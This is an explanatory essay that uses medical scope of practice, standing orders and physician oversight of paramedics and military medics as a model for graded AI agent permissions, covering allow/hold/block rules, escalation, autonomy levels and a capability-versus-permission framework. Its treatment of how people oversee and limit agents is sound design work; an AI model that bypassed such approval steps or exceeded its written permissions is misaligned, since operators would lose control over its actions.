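# Medical Scope of Practice and Standing Orders as a Model for Graded AI Agent Permissions

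## How medicine lets people treat patients without a doctor present

Outside hospitals in the United States, emergency treatment usually comes from medics, paramedics and nurses rather than physicians. They examine the patient, then choose and give a treatment, which may include drugs they have no authority to prescribe. The law lets them do this because a physician has specified in advance which patients may have which treatment, and because they can call a clinician when a case does not fit those instructions. This arrangement is one possible model for people who deploy AI systems that can send messages, change files and spend money. Such systems are most useful when they can do some of this unattended, and their operators must decide how much to allow and when the system has to stop and ask.

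### One dose of ketamine

The U.S. Army (2025) issues its helicopter evacuation crews a book of treatment instructions, the *Standard Medical Operating Guidelines* (current edition 26 November 2025). A unit's physician and its commander both sign and date an approval page near the front. Before signing, the physician may change the instructions or add drugs to suit the unit's mission and its crews' training.

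Suppose the two sign in January. In June, a flight paramedic from the unit picks up a soldier with a broken thigh, who weighs 70 kilograms and rates the pain at seven out of ten. The pain instructions class any score from four to ten as moderate to severe. One of the drugs they list for pain at that level is ketamine, an anesthetic that relieves pain at low doses. The listed dose is 0.1 to 0.3 milligrams per kilogram into a vein, or 7 to 21 milligrams for this soldier, repeated every 10 to 30 minutes as needed. The instructions recommend starting low and increasing the dose while monitoring vital signs, so the paramedic gives 7 milligrams and waits. Ketamine is a controlled substance, meaning federal law restricts it because people misuse it, and the paramedic could not have prescribed it. No physician has seen the soldier, and nobody has phoned one.

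Two people made that decision, five months apart. The physician chose the drug, the degree of pain that justifies it, the dose range and the interval between doses, and the paramedic judged whether this soldier was in that much pain and where in the range to start. How much the physician specifies can vary even for the same drug. The 75th Ranger Regiment's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook*, written for the medics of an Army special operations unit, gives the same intravenous dose of ketamine but requires the medic to push it slowly over a full minute, because a fast push can stop the patient's breathing. The medic must then reassess after 10 minutes and wait 30 minutes before repeating the dose.

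The physician's part of the decision is a *standing order*, a written order signed in advance that lets someone else treat any patient who meets stated conditions. Standing orders usually sit inside a *protocol*, the step-by-step instructions for treating a given problem. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the 75th Ranger Regiment distinguishes them. Before contacting a physician, its medics may carry out only the portions of a protocol marked as standing orders. The rest of the protocol is guidance for after the call.

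A standing order operates inside a *scope of practice*, the set of acts that a class of health worker may lawfully perform. For civilians, state law sets this scope. LSU Law, in an undated guide to medical delegation, describes a spectrum of tasks. Anyone in a medical office may do the billing or maintain simple equipment. Nursing and laboratory work require professional skill, and some of it also requires a physician's supervision. Only physicians may perform surgery. The rules vary by state, so a nurse in one state may do what only a physician may do in another. States also sort emergency workers into levels, with paramedics near the top. A physician cannot expand a worker's scope of practice by signing an order. The *Protecting Patient Access to Emergency Medications Act of 2017* lets ambulance crews give controlled drugs without a physician present only where state law authorizes it and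 an order also covers it.

A signed order also authorizes only certain people to act on it. The 75th Ranger Regiment restricts its standing orders to medics who currently belong to the regiment, have passed its own assessment, and have been granted a scope of practice by name by their supervising physician. Civilian law has similar requirements. To give controlled drugs under the 2017 act, an ambulance worker needs a state license or *certification*, which is proof, usually by examination, of meeting a set standard of competence. The worker also needs *credentialing*, a local decision that a named person may perform specific acts in a specific service.

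The *medical director* is the physician who makes that local decision, approving the protocols of an ambulance service or military unit and deciding who may use them. A *supervising provider* is any licensed clinician who delegates acts, can be consulted and reviews the work. The medical director is often also a supervising provider, but a paramedic may follow protocols that one physician approved and get advice over the radio from another.

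*Indirect medical control* is supervision before and after treatment, through protocols, training and the review of records. The soldier in June received ketamine under indirect control only. If he had reacted in a way the protocol did not cover, the paramedic would have called for *direct medical control*, which is instruction from a clinician during treatment. Clinicians usually give these instructions remotely, but *EMS, Prehospital Care*, a guide from EMRA, an association of emergency physicians in training, also counts a physician working beside the crew as direct control. Congress included remote instructions in the 2017 act as "verbal orders", which a physician or another qualified clinician gives by radio, telephone or similar means when the crew requests them for a specific patient. Ranger medics must contact a physician as soon as feasible, and the regiment considers it extremely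 rare for a medic to have no working radio, phone or computer.

### From corpsmen to paramedics

Armed forces have long relied on caregivers who are not physicians. The U.S. Navy founded its Hospital Corps in 1898, and its corpsmen are often the only medical help aboard a ship or with a unit of Marines. Army combat medics train to the standard of a civilian emergency medical technician and then learn further procedures, such as cutting an emergency airway through the neck. They may perform these further procedures only while in military service, even though they still know how to do them after they leave.

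By the 1960s the United States had a shortage of general physicians and a supply of former military corpsmen. The PA History Society's *1957 to 1970* describes how Duke University came to train these corpsmen to assist physicians. In 1957 the physician Eugene Stead and the nurse Thelma Ingles began training nurses at Duke as direct assistants to physicians, but the program closed after the national nursing league refused to accredit it. Stead then turned to former corpsmen. In 1965 Duke enrolled four former Navy corpsmen in the first program for what became known as physician assistants. That same year Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, which brought millions of new patients to a system already short of physicians.

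California prosecuted Roger Whittaker, a former Navy operating-room technician who was assisting a neurosurgeon, George Stevenson, for practicing medicine without a license. The court found both men guilty and imposed a small fine. The dispute reportedly arose because California had no law that let a surgeon delegate such work to a qualified person who was not a physician. In September 1970, when the whole country had about 150 physician assistants, California became the first state to pass an enabling law for them. By 2025, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Physician Assistant Profession*, more than 315 programs had graduated over 219,000 people, and physician assistants could prescribe in most states.

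Ambulance services changed in the same decade. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences described most American ambulances as unsuitable for the work, short of supplies and staffed by untrained attendants. A year later the Freedom House Ambulance Service started in Pittsburgh's Hill District, the first in the country with crews trained beyond basic first aid. The review *Transforming Emergency Care Through Telemedicine* recounts that fire crews in Miami sent patients' heart rhythms to the hospital by radio so that physicians there could guide the first treatment.

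Early paramedics relied heavily on radio contact with physicians. Mark Mosier, who worked in Oregon and Washington, described it to HMP Global Learning Network as "a mother-may-I system", in which crews had to call a physician even to give aspirin. Sharon King, who became a paramedic in Arkansas in 1986, recalled having no written protocols at all. As protocols and training improved, physicians put more of their decisions in written protocols instead of giving them by radio. Some medical directors now regard the routine call as a 40-year-old bad habit, StatPearls reports, and it can delay care. Others still value it.

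Until recently, it was unclear whether the law allowed emergency crews to give controlled drugs under a standing order. The American Hospital Association warned in 2017 that patients in pain might wait longer for treatment if crews could not rely on standing orders. Congress authorized such orders that November. The Drug Enforcement Administration's regulations, *Registering Emergency Medical Services Agencies* (2026), came into force more than eight years later, on 9 March 2026.

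Delegation lets emergency crews treat more patients, and treat them sooner, than physicians could in person. American crews answered some 60 million calls in 2024, far more than physicians could attend, and a patient having a seizure cannot wait for a physician to arrive. A physician can treat thousands of people through one good order, but a bad order can reach just as many, and the physician will not be there to notice. Crew members have less training than physicians and may misjudge the patient or the dose. One member of the public told the Drug Enforcement Administration that over-medication in the field had already killed people, and objected that the rule widened authority without adding training in calculating doses by weight. The agency agreed that crews need proper training but replied that it has no power to set training requirements, which are the responsibility of the states and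 other authorities.

The agency's own worry was theft. Ambulance workers give these drugs while, in its words, "relying on the authority of others," often where nobody else can observe them. The record of each dose must therefore identify both the person who gave it and the physician whose order allowed it.

### What an AI agent does, and what can stop it

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. A chatbot asked for the cheapest flight to Denver replies with text, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, fill in the form and pay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment, such as a computer with a browser and a file system.

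The language model at the center of a typical agent produces only text. Some of that text follows a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a request to buy a ticket for a particular flight with a particular card. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

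Each request therefore passes through ordinary software, which can check it against a list of rules before acting on it. A *permission* is a rule that allows an action to run at once, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves or refuses it. For a travel agent program, a company might allow all flight searches, hold any purchase above $500 for a manager, and block all changes to employees' bank details.

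Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it operates without its user's involvement, separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator has a great deal if it is left to process figures all day in the background. The researchers define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer. In medicine, too, being able to do something is separate from being allowed to do it alone. Whittaker was convicted despite his skill, and a Ranger medic may not use the regiment's standing orders in a civilian job, however well he has learned them.

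The three software answers also have rough medical counterparts. An allowed action resembles a treatment under a standing order, a held action resembles a call for direct medical control, and a blocked action resembles a treatment outside the scope of practice. An agent that must ask about everything leaves its user approving routine actions, like the physician approving aspirin over Mosier's radio.

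### The proposal

A designer who took medicine as the model would start an agent with narrow authority under written orders, in which someone responsible for the agent specifies which actions it may take, under what conditions and up to what limits. Good results in its reviewed work would justify a *promotion*, which lets the agent take more actions without a person checking them first. Poor results would justify a *demotion*. Outside the written limits, the agent would have to *escalate*, meaning stop and pass the decision to a supervisor. Utah has applied much of this structure to AI in its 2026 trials of AI prescribing. Some proposals go further and would license AI systems much as states license clinicians.

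Whether the scheme works depends on which parts of the medical structure require a trained, licensed human as the delegate. Some parts clearly do not. A program can check a payment against a spending limit at least as reliably as a paramedic can check a dose against a range, and it can automatically record whose order it acted under.

Other parts depend on the person giving care. The Ranger pain protocol opens by warning that pain is subjective and that the medic should judge the individual and the injury, "not this protocol alone". It can leave that judgment to the medic because the medic is trained to make it. The regiment can also revoke the privileges of a medic who breaks its standards, and a civilian who oversteps may face prosecution or the loss of a license. A physician who signs an order months ahead can count on the medic wanting to avoid these penalties, but a software agent has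 no license or career to lose.

Ranger medics also have a rule that they should not perform any protocol step they haven't been trained to do. The rule depends on medics knowing what their training covered, and a medic can remember whether he was taught to place a chest tube. An AI agent, however, may confidently request an action that it handles badly, so its operator has to find the limits of its competence by testing it before writing the order.

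## Deciding which actions a medic or an agent may take

A physician can write a standing order only for an act that paramedics are already allowed to perform. U.S. states decide which acts civilian ambulance crews may perform, and they generally start from the same national list.

### The national list

The list comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which has an office for emergency medical services (EMS). NHTSA's *National EMS Scope of Practice Model 2019* (2021) has no legal force until a state adopts it. But by 2013, every state used the skills in an earlier edition as the minimum for its emergency medical technicians and paramedics.

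The model has four levels. In 1996 the states had at least 44 between them. Emergency medical responders give first care until an ambulance arrives, and many are firefighters, police officers or lifeguards. Emergency medical technicians (EMTs) make up most of the workforce and can care for a patient all the way to the hospital. Advanced EMTs may also give a limited range of riskier treatments, including some drugs through a vein. Paramedics may do the most, and NHTSA expects them to weigh complex risks and benefits. A few acts separate the levels:

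| Act | Responder | EMT | Advanced EMT | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a tourniquet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treat a severe allergic reaction with an epinephrine auto-injector | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start an intravenous line | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put a breathing tube into the windpipe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cut an emergency airway through the neck | No | No | No | Yes |

The level of medic allowed to give a drug can depend on its packaging. A responder may give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, from a nasal spray that holds one measured dose. Only advanced EMTs and paramedics may give a nasal drug they must measure themselves. The manufacturer sets the dose in the spray, so the responder cannot measure it wrong.

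Whether an action is permitted can also depend on the circumstances. In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, NHTSA added injections into muscle to the everyday work of EMTs, but it added vaccinations only for public health emergencies. An EMT who gives a flu shot when there is no such emergency would be using a permitted technique but acting outside the model's list.

When considering proposed additions to the list, NHTSA's expert panel weighed the expected benefit against the risk to patients, the cost of extra teaching, the effort of keeping skills current and the supervision required. The panel rejected acts that needed more training and experience but brought no significant measurable benefit. It had limited evidence. NHTSA concedes that research may show that a treatment works but generally does not show which level of worker should give it.

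### Four conditions for every act

NHTSA requires even a paramedic to meet four conditions for each act on the paramedic list before performing it. The paramedic must be educated (trained), certified (tested by an outside body), licensed (given legal authority by the state) and credentialed (approved by the local medical director) for that act.

Each condition defines a set of acts. Call the four sets E, C, L and K, in the order above, with K for credentialed. The person may perform only the acts that belong to all four, which mathematicians call the intersection of the sets:

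permitted acts = E ∩ C ∩ L ∩ K

Take a paramedic who used to be a Navy corpsman. He has learned to start intravenous lines, to put a breathing tube into the windpipe (*intubation*) and to stitch wounds, and he has passed tests in all three. His state licenses paramedics to start lines and intubate. It also licenses them to paralyze a patient with drugs to make intubation easier, but his course did not cover that. His medical director has approved him for lines and intubation. His four sets are therefore:

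- E = {lines, intubation, stitching}
- C = {lines, intubation, stitching}
- L = {lines, intubation, paralyzing drugs}
- K = {lines, intubation}

On shift, the medic may start IV lines and intubate. He may not stitch a wound, because his civilian license does not cover it even though he knows how, or paralyze a patient, which the state permits but nobody has taught or tested him to do. On his day off, he drives through another county and stops at a crash. No medical director there has approved him, so K is empty, and so is the intersection. He can press on a wound, as any bystander can, but he may not intubate. NHTSA gives versions of all these cases.

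The sets also change over time, and C can shrink unnoticed. *Assessment of the level of knowledge about first aid among Polish army soldiers* describes a 66-hour military course that ends in a theory exam with a pass mark of 90%. Yet earlier reports had generally found Polish soldiers' first-aid knowledge insufficient. One possible reason is that the army may not always enforce its requirement that some soldiers renew their certificates.

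In some states, a medical director can shorten the list of permitted actions but cannot add to it. The South Dakota Board of Medical and Osteopathic Examiners (2018), in its *South Dakota Scope of Practice Guide for Emergency Medical Services Personnel*, lets a director limit what workers at any level do, but only the board can add actions. The Ohio Department of Public Safety (2025), in *Scope of Practice*, also lets directors limit actions but not add them, even if they provide extra training. A director in Ohio may also require crews to call for approval before certain treatments.

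This protects patients from an overconfident director, but it can also delay good ideas. Responders began giving naloxone because medical directors wanted them to, before the standard courses and licenses covered it. Ohio does let crews go beyond their usual scope in research studies approved by its state board. Texas gives the local physician much more freedom. As medical director, that physician, rather than a state list, largely decides what crews may do. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Requirements for an Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Provider License* (2026) describes ambulance care there as "a delegated practice".

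### Tiers of care on the battlefield

The U.S. armed forces teach battlefield treatment in four tiers, following guidelines called Tactical Combat Casualty Care. All service members learn to stop heavy bleeding with a tourniquet. Combat lifesavers, whose main job isn't medicine, also learn skills such as releasing trapped air from the chest with a needle. Combat medics and corpsmen learn to cut an emergency airway and to give fluids and drugs through a vein. Combat paramedics and providers, such as physician assistants and physicians, learn the most advanced procedures.

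These tiers do not match the civilian levels. Under the national model, only paramedics may cut an emergency airway, but Army medics, whose civilian equivalent is the EMT, may also do so on duty. The Army sets medics' tasks and military physicians supervise their work, so no state's EMT list applies. When a medic leaves the Army and joins an ambulance service as an EMT, E stays the same, but L becomes the state's EMT list and K becomes whatever the new medical director approves.

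Four things that can look like authority in a military unit are easy to confuse:

- Rank settles who gives orders. A captain can send a medic to a particular casualty but cannot authorize a rifleman to cut an airway.
- Certification is evidence of competence. A soldier may hold a paramedic certificate while working as a mechanic.
- Position is the job a person currently fills, such as flight paramedic. It determines which patients the person meets and what equipment is at hand.
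- Medical sign-off is the military counterpart of credentialing, and it comes from a physician.

A medic's clinical authority comes from a physician's sign-off, within the scope that the service has set. The physician will want to see the medic's certificate and will usually sign only for people in the right position, but a medic who meets both conditions still needs the signature. Rank gives no clinical authority, so a young medic with a physician's approval may treat a general, but the general may provide only the care that every service member learns.

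### Evidence on which acts are safe to delegate

Research on three emergency treatments suggests where the limits should fall. The simplest is the tourniquet. In 1998 Stanley McChrystal, commander of the 75th Ranger Regiment, made medical training one of four priorities for every Ranger, alongside shooting, fitness and small-unit tactics. *Eliminating Preventable Death on the Battlefield* (Kotwal, Montgomery and colleagues, 2011) examined what happened to the regiment's 419 battle casualties between October 2001 and March 2010.

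Thirty-two of the Ranger casualties died. From autopsies and treatment records, the researchers judged that better hospital care might have saved one of them, and that more treatment before the hospital would not have saved any of the others. An earlier review of 982 deaths across the U.S. forces had classed 24% as potentially survivable. Excluding soldiers who returned to duty within three days, 10.7% of the Ranger casualties died before reaching a medical facility, compared with 16.4% for American ground troops as a whole.

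Non-medics also did some of this work. Rangers with no medical job applied 42% of the regiment's 89 tourniquets, and Kotwal and colleagues found no complications from any of them. Of the casualties who received a tourniquet, 94% survived. Eighty-one casualties treated themselves with a packet of pills containing an antibiotic and two painkillers.

The survival figures don't isolate the effect of training everyone, because the regiment had also made its combat leaders responsible for casualty care and kept a registry of treatments so that it could correct mistakes quickly. The researchers also compared an elite raiding force with the whole military, and three of them worked for the regiment's parent command. But by 2021 the regiment had counted 813 battle casualties and 62 deaths, and it still had no preventable deaths before the hospital. The tourniquet results are more useful for deciding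 what to delegate, because they show what happened when people without medical jobs performed one specific act.

Cutting an emergency airway is far harder. Between September 2007 and July 2009, 72 casualties arrived at American combat hospitals in Iraq and Afghanistan after the procedure had been attempted on the way. Medics in the field failed in 15 of 45 attempts, or 33%. Physicians and physician assistants at aid stations failed in 4 of 27, or 15%. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, and the medics also worked closer to the fighting. Still, their failure rate was three to five times that of civilian paramedics. They had practiced on plastic dummies, with no hospital placements during their initial training, and some may have treated their first real patient under fire.

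*Successful Surgical Airway Performance in the Combat Prehospital Setting* (2023) gives success rates of 0 to 82% in American combat settings, compared with more than 90% in civilian ones. In one later group of 34 casualties, the success rate was higher than in the earlier group of 72 but still below the civilian rate. Medics on evacuation helicopters had performed 18 of the 24 procedures for which records identified the type of provider, so the type of provider may explain some of the improvement.

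A controlled trial of intubation in children ran in Los Angeles and Orange counties from March 1994 to January 1997. Paramedics treated 830 children who needed help to breathe, almost all aged 12 or younger. On some days crews used only a bag and mask, pressing the mask over the child's face and squeezing air into the lungs by hand. On other days they started with the bag and mask and then intubated. NEJM Clinician reports that 30% of the children in the bag-and-mask group survived, compared with 26% in the intubation group. The proportions with a good neurological outcome were 23% and 20%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

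The trial found no benefit from intubating children, even though more than 2,500 paramedics had trained in children's airways beforehand. It did not prove that intubation harmed them. *Simple resuscitation method is best for children in out-of-hospital emergency settings*, a U.S. government summary, reports that the researchers recommended leaving the intubation of children to hospitals. That advice is limited because crews knew from the date which treatment a child would get, and because both ambulance systems had short journeys to the hospital. A child two hours from a hospital might do better with intubation.

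Researchers are still studying the question three decades later. UC Davis' *Pediatric Prehospital Airway Resuscitation Trial* began by comparing the bag and mask alone with the bag and mask followed by a device that sits above the opening of the windpipe. Its second stage will test intubation. Bosson (2026), in *Pediatric Prehospital Airway Resuscitation Trial (Pedi-PART) Study Closure*, told crews in Los Angeles County that they would stop enrolling children on 17 March 2026 and would not take part in the second stage. The national model still lists intubation for paramedics with no age limit.

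It is more useful to compare each act with the best simpler thing the same person could do in the time available than to rank the acts by failure rate alone. Medics failed at a third of their emergency airways, but there is a good case for letting them try, because a casualty with severe face and throat injuries may have no other way to breathe and will die within minutes without one. The case for intubating a child is weaker, because a bag and mask did at least as well.

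### What an agent can do and what it may do

For AI agents, researchers have mostly defined levels of autonomy instead of lists of acts. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with a single request, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022:

1. With the user as operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
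2. With the user as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. With the user as consultant, the agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences along the way. The user can comment, pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. With the user as approver, the agent works alone and involves the user only in high-consequence situations.
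5. With the user as observer, the agent does everything, and the user can do little except shut it down in an emergency.

These levels clearly describe the user's part in the work, but they give a company no method for choosing between them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes a method, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, that gives each system two ratings. The capability level describes what the system can technically do, from recognizing patterns on request (C1) to running an entire operation (C5). The allowed level, from A1 to A5, describes what the company permits it to do.

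At A1 the system does one small task each time a person calls on it. At A2 it gives advice, and people take all the actions. At A3 it does multi-step work under supervision, and a person must approve each action unless someone can reverse it or limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and limits in advance, then leave the system to work, even where its actions may be irreversible. At A5 the company sets policies and the system runs the operation within them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

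A system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3 permission. Reviewers then choose a lower level if they find the risk unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can replace badly sized equipment once it is down a well. The researchers present the two cases as proof that the framework manages risk effectively, but they give no error rates or accident figures, so the cases show only that a company can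 use the method.

The medical rule further divides both capability and permission. Capability splits into what an agent is able to do (E) and what it has done reliably in tests (C). Permission splits into what the law and company policy allow (L) and what the person responsible for this particular agent has switched on (K). Separating E from C matters because an agent that writes good database commands in general may never have been tested on this company's database. Separating L from K matters because an action that company policy allows may be wrong for a team that handles medical records.

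Software can also enforce the rule that a local supervisor may narrow the list but not widen it. If a program calculates an agent's permissions as the overlap between the company's list and the team's list, a team manager can remove actions but cannot add any that the company's list lacks, because the overlap contains only actions on both lists. The calculation ignores rank, so a vice president has no authority to tell an agent to skip an approval step, just as the captain in the rifleman example has no clinical authority.

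### Sorting an agent's actions

Both sets of autonomy levels rate a whole system, whereas scope of practice covers individual acts. An agent's permissions can also be set for each action, because the surrounding program checks each request separately. The same agent might search files without supervision but need approval for every payment. To decide how much supervision an action needs, a designer can ask how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how long the action can wait.

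Harm depends on how often an action is taken as well as how severe each mistake is. A paramedic treats one patient at a time, but an agent can repeat a small mistake thousands of times in an hour, so an action that is harmless once may need a cap on how often the agent takes it. Harm also depends on what else the agent may do. Reading customer records and sending email are each fairly safe, but an agent that may do both can leak the records. Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system for a similar reason. The parts of their data agent are each rated C3, but together they reach C4.

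In medicine, too, some actions are dangerous in combination. Ten of the 72 battlefield airways followed a failed attempt by a physician or physician assistant to intubate a patient they had already paralyzed with drugs. The patient could no longer breathe unaided, so someone had to cut an airway. Anyone allowed to take the first step of such a sequence needs a way to deal with the consequences if a later step fails.

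Whether an action is reversible depends on who notices the mistake and when. Zheng and colleagues classify a command to a chemical plant as irreversible and a change to stored program code as reversible, because the storage system keeps the earlier version. They also describe their data repairs as reversible, but a bad repair does lasting damage if other systems use the data before anyone catches it. A designer should therefore ask how soon someone would find a mistake, as well as whether the action can be undone.

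Urgency matters because delaying an action can do harm. A payment that can wait until morning is held up only a few hours, but an intruder copying customer records at 3 a.m. takes more of them with every minute spent waiting for approval.

The table below applies these questions to an agent that looks after an online shop's servers.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Permission |
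|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stalled program | Slight | Yes | Not for long | Allow |
| Lock an account after suspicious logins | Moderate: may shut out a real customer | Yes | No | Allow, up to a set number per hour |
| Email every customer | Moderate | No | Yes | Hold for approval |
| Delete the only backup | Severe | No | Yes | Block |
| Disconnect a server while an intruder copies records | Serious: lost sales | Partly | No | Allow under narrow written conditions |

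The last row is the agent's equivalent of the emergency airway. Disconnecting the server closes the shop, and the agent will sometimes do it in response to a false alarm. But a rule that holds every disruptive action for approval would let the intruder keep copying until somebody woke up. The designer should first look for a less drastic option, as the bag and mask is for the medic. If blocking the intruder's connection would stop the copying and keep the shop open, the agent should have permission to do that, and disconnecting the server can wait for a person's approval.

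Sometimes a designer can make the action itself safer, as the makers of the naloxone spray did. For example, an agent that helps customers who have forgotten their passwords could have a tool that sends one fixed message, with a reset link, to the address already on the customer's account. The agent chooses only the customer, so the program can let it send the message without asking. If the agent had a tool for sending any email to anyone, someone would have to check what it wrote.

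## Writing a standing order that a person or a program can follow

When a physician authorizes medics to give a drug, the standing order must state who may give it, to whom, how much, and when to stop. A company that lets an agent disconnect a server under narrow conditions must write those conditions down too. A medic can use common sense where the wording falls short, but a program applies the words exactly as written.

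### Two orders compared

The 75th Ranger Regiment's handbook contains an order for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can block the airway and lower blood pressure within minutes. The British equivalent of a standing order is a *Patient Group Direction*. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* list 17 details that every direction must contain, including the dates when it applies and the records staff must keep. The UK Health Security Agency's *Influenza vaccine (IIV and LAIV) Patient Group Direction (PGD)* (2026) covers this winter's flu vaccines in England.

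| Part of the order | Ranger order for anaphylaxis | English direction for flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Medics serving in the regiment whom the medical director has approved | Nurses, pharmacists, paramedics and some other registered professionals, each authorized by name |
| Who qualifies | Anyone whose signs fit anaphylaxis and affect the airway or circulation | Groups defined by age, pregnancy, illness, living situation or job, each from a set date |
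| Who is excluded | Nobody | Babies under six months, people with a confirmed severe allergy to the vaccine, most people already vaccinated this season, and others |
| Act and dose | Epinephrine, 0.3 to 0.5 milligrams, into the outer thigh muscle | 0.5 milliliters by injection, or 0.2 milliliters as a nasal spray |
| Maximum | Repeat every five minutes as needed, with no limit on the number | One dose a season, or two for some young children, at least four weeks apart |
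| When to call | Contact a physician as soon as feasible | Refer excluded patients to their family doctor or a prescriber, as appropriate |
| What to record | Diagnosis and treatment, after returning to base | Consent, injection site and the reason for any exclusion |
| Who approved it | The medical director | A pharmacist, a doctor, a midwife and the health service's director of vaccination |
| When it expires | No date on the order itself | 1 April 2027 |

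The handbook's anaphylaxis page covers only the patient and the treatment. The rules on who may use it, when to call and what to record are at the front of the book, and medics learn them in training. A programmer who copied only the anaphylaxis page would leave those rules out.

The Ranger order also leaves the diagnosis to the medic. No test confirms anaphylaxis in the field, so the 75th Ranger Regiment lists three sets of signs, any one of which makes it likely. The first is a sudden reaction of the skin or lips with either trouble breathing or signs of low blood pressure. The second is a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) below 90 after contact with something the patient is known to be allergic to. The third is two or more kinds of sign soon after contact with a likely cause.

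British guidance is more cautious about which treatments suit a direction. *Patient group directions* (2013), from NICE, which advises the English health service on good practice, recommends against using one when the diagnosis is uncertain. It also rules out long-term conditions such as diabetes, and drugs such as insulin that need frequent dose changes. Flu vaccination is much more suitable because staff can check most of the criteria from a date of birth, a medical record and a few questions, and one dose usually completes the treatment.

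Someone excluded from the flu direction may still need the vaccine. UKHSA explains that the vaccine may be safe for that person, but staff need some other authorization to give it, such as a prescriber's instruction for that one patient. An agent's rules should likewise separate dangerous actions, which the program should always refuse, from actions that the rules' writer didn't foresee, which it should pass to a supervisor.

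Local managers may not change the flu direction's clinical content, and doing so invalidates the signatures. Each vaccinator must sign the current version before using it. NICE limits every direction to three years. The U.S. Army's *2023 SMOG Digital* (2023), an earlier edition of the instructions for its helicopter crews, requires a review at least twice a year and whenever the commander or medical director changes. Expiry dates are useful because a forgotten order lapses without anyone having to cancel it.

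Britain has also begun to separate the decision to vaccinate from the injection. Under a Patient Group Direction, the named professional must give the vaccine personally. A *Vaccine Group Direction*, a newer legal form with the same clinical content, lets pharmacists delegate the preparation, injection and record-keeping to other trained staff, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Flu and Childhood flu vac* (2026). It replaces national protocols that ended on 31 March, as described in Public Health Wales' *Preparing for the update to Human Medicines Regulations 4 March 2026* (2026). A company could divide an agent's work in the same way, with a person deciding whether a case qualifies and the agent doing the rest.

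### Flow charts for sick soldiers

The U.S. Army gives medics a flow chart for each common complaint, such as a cough or a sore ankle, because choosing a treatment takes a series of questions. This system is called *algorithm-directed troop medical care*. According to an older Army course text, the charts let medics use advanced medical logic within the limits of their training.

NextGen Combat Medic's *Enabling Medics to manage Sick Call*, a guide for senior medics and physician assistants, describes a typical morning. Soldiers walk into the aid station before exercise. A medic measures their vital signs, asks about the problem, examines them and works through the chart, which can lead to minor care, a consultation with a more experienced medic, or referral to a supervising provider. Minor care means self-care advice and simple treatment, including medicines from an approved list. A unit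 can lengthen or shorten that list in a memo.

In one of the guide's examples, a soldier has a cough and congestion. The medic finds no reason on the chart to refer him, decides he probably has a viral infection, and chooses acetaminophen, cough drops and a decongestant. The medic also wants him to rest for 24 hours, which requires the physician assistant's signature. The visit takes about 15 minutes of the medic's time and two minutes of the physician assistant's. In another example, a soldier felt a snap in his ankle and still cannot put weight on it comfortably. The medic uses the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, and refers him.

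A medic can be more cautious than the chart requires. If the chart leads to minor care but something about the patient seems wrong, the medic can still refer the patient, and the guide's template for medical notes includes that option. If the chart calls for a provider, the medic should refer the patient even if the problem looks minor. A similar rule would suit an agent, which could ask for approval more often than its rules require but never less often.

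The charts do not replace training. The Army recommends 36 hours of teaching and four weeks of supervised practice, although a shorter option takes one week and requires the medic to screen at least 20 soldiers. The guide calls 36 hours of direct teaching unrealistic for a busy unit and suggests spreading it over a year.

### Evidence from vaccination and ambulance work

Researchers have studied standing orders most thoroughly in vaccination. The review *Improving Vaccine Coverage Among Older Adults and High-Risk Patients* includes one study of standing orders, from clinics in Minnesota. The study tracked several vaccines, including one against pneumococcal bacteria, a common cause of pneumonia. Among patients aged 19 to 64, coverage with that vaccine rose from 10% to 23% at one site and from 24% to 60% at another. Vaccination fell in 2 of the study's 13 measurements. The researchers didn't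 randomly assign clinics to use standing orders, so other changes may explain part of the rise.

An older review, *How to optimise the coverage rate of infant and adult immunisations*, reports that standing orders raised flu and pneumococcal vaccination more than computerized reminders did. This is plausible because a busy physician still has to act on a reminder, while a standing order lets a nurse vaccinate the patient immediately. Even so, Albert, Nowalk and colleagues (2012) described standing orders as underused in *Standing orders for influenza and pneumococcal polysaccharide vaccination*, which reports a 2009 survey of 880 American physicians.

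These results measure how many people received a vaccine, not how often staff vaccinated someone the order excluded, which is the kind of error that matters most when delegating to an agent. Vaccination is also unusually easy to delegate, because the dose rarely varies and a doubtful case can usually wait.

Ambulance protocols cover less predictable situations, and departures from them are harder to define. The Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health (2026) tells crews that its protocols describe "what you may do, not what you must do." A Nevada crew may therefore decide against giving a listed drug, but it may not exceed the maximum dose. An auditor who counted every omitted step as a violation would understate crews' compliance. The Army's 2023 flight instructions likewise define a competent practitioner as someone who also knows when not to intervene.

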